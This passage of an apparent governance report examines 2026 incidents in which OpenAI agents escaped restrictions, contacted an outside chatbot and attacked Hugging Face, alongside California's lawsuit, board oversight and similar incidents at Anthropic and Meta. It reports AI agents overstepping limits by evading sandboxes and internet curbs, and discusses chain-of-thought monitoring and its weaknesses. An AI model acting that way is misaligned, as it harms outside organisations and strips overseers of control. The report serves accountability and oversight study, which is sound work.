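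OpenAI's most useful change for oversight is adding a procedure for misbehaving agents to its existing incident plan. The procedure will list the behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past restrictions and unauthorised contact between agents. It will also specify who may pause work, who notifies affected outsiders and who approves a restart. With such a rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would not have had to rely on their judgement alone. As published, the procedure does not specify when to tell the SSC. The committee could fix this by adding one line, and could reserve for itself the decision to restart after the most serious incidents.

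OpenAI has also expanded chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Brockman has said that such monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, so even full coverage could miss misbehaviour.

According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), another agent got past its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Compared with 27 June, this response suggests that staff had become much more willing to halt work, but the incident also shows that the summer's repairs had not contained every agent.

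Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. This is the decision where one would most expect the SSC to be involved. But executives can also cancel a release themselves, so the cancellation alone does not show that the committee was involved.

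On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. This should help boards as well as the public, since a company that has to explain an incident to outsiders within days will find it harder to leave its directors uninformed.

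According to the account of its risk management published on 18 November, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain models during research, before the first safety review. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that only a few staff used, so it might never have reached that review. A model can do serious harm at the research stage, which is also when staff are most likely to have turned off its safeguards for testing. The SSC should therefore be told about dangerous research models when work on them starts.

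### California's lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. Some of them overlap with facts that OpenAI has published, but others are supported only by the state's account.

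| California's allegation | What OpenAI has said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Staff saw signs in May, June and early July, and some could have prompted an earlier response | Whether anyone understood a warning and set it aside |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this | What counts as losing control, and how serious each case was |
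| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring | Its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests | Whether its earlier statements were misleading |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | It admits no such breach in its technical report | Which policies, and who knew |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively and will continue to | What the subpoenas required and what OpenAI withheld |

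California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". He shortened this to "80 known incidents" when he announced the suit, and press reports repeated that number. The total could include dozens of agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it details of all the incidents, so it may not know how many were serious either. Even if most were trivial, the SSC should have had the figure before the Attorney General did, but we don't know whether it did.

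The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company learned of the attack. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own tool issued an alert on 19 July, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face's announcement three days earlier clearly helped them connect the alert to the attack. The agents had finished the attack six days before the alert.

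OpenAI rejects the state's portrayal of it as careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand the problem. He pointed to the technical report, the separate independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The publications are unusually detailed, but the independent report covered only a short period, and Pusateri does not explain the figure of 80 in the remarks quoted by The Vanguard USA.

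Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI may have put release schedules ahead of its safety teams' warnings, which an independent committee exists to prevent. The dated record shows slow escalation and a quick restart, which fit his claim but also fit a simpler explanation, that staff did not understand what they were looking at.

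The lawsuit may eventually help to show whether the directors heard about the message board, the crashed server or the restart. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. But if the case reaches the exchange of evidence, California could ask for the SSC's minutes and papers from May to July. The public may not see them if the parties settle first or a judge keeps the documents sealed.

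### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems in 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had accidentally left the models in environments without proper isolation. It considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. That seems fair for the attack itself, but Anthropic was also slow to notice, since it did not begin reviewing its transcripts until two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic published an account of three incidents on 30 July.

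The directors' role in these cases is harder to assess. OpenAI at least identified the committee that would oversee its investigation. Anthropic's board could have demanded an explanation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review. At Meta, the obvious body for such oversight is the Audit and Risk Oversight Committee.

Not For Private Gain's list does not include Google. OpenAI's claim that every major developer has identified the same problem may cover Google, but Pusateri gave no example, and the claim is no substitute for Google's own account. If Google DeepMind had a similar incident, Alphabet's new risk and compliance committee would be the natural body to report it to.

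To compare these boards, an outsider would need to know when a director first heard about each incident and what that director then asked managers to do. OpenAI's technical report timestamps the agents' actions to the minute but includes neither fact about OpenAI's board.
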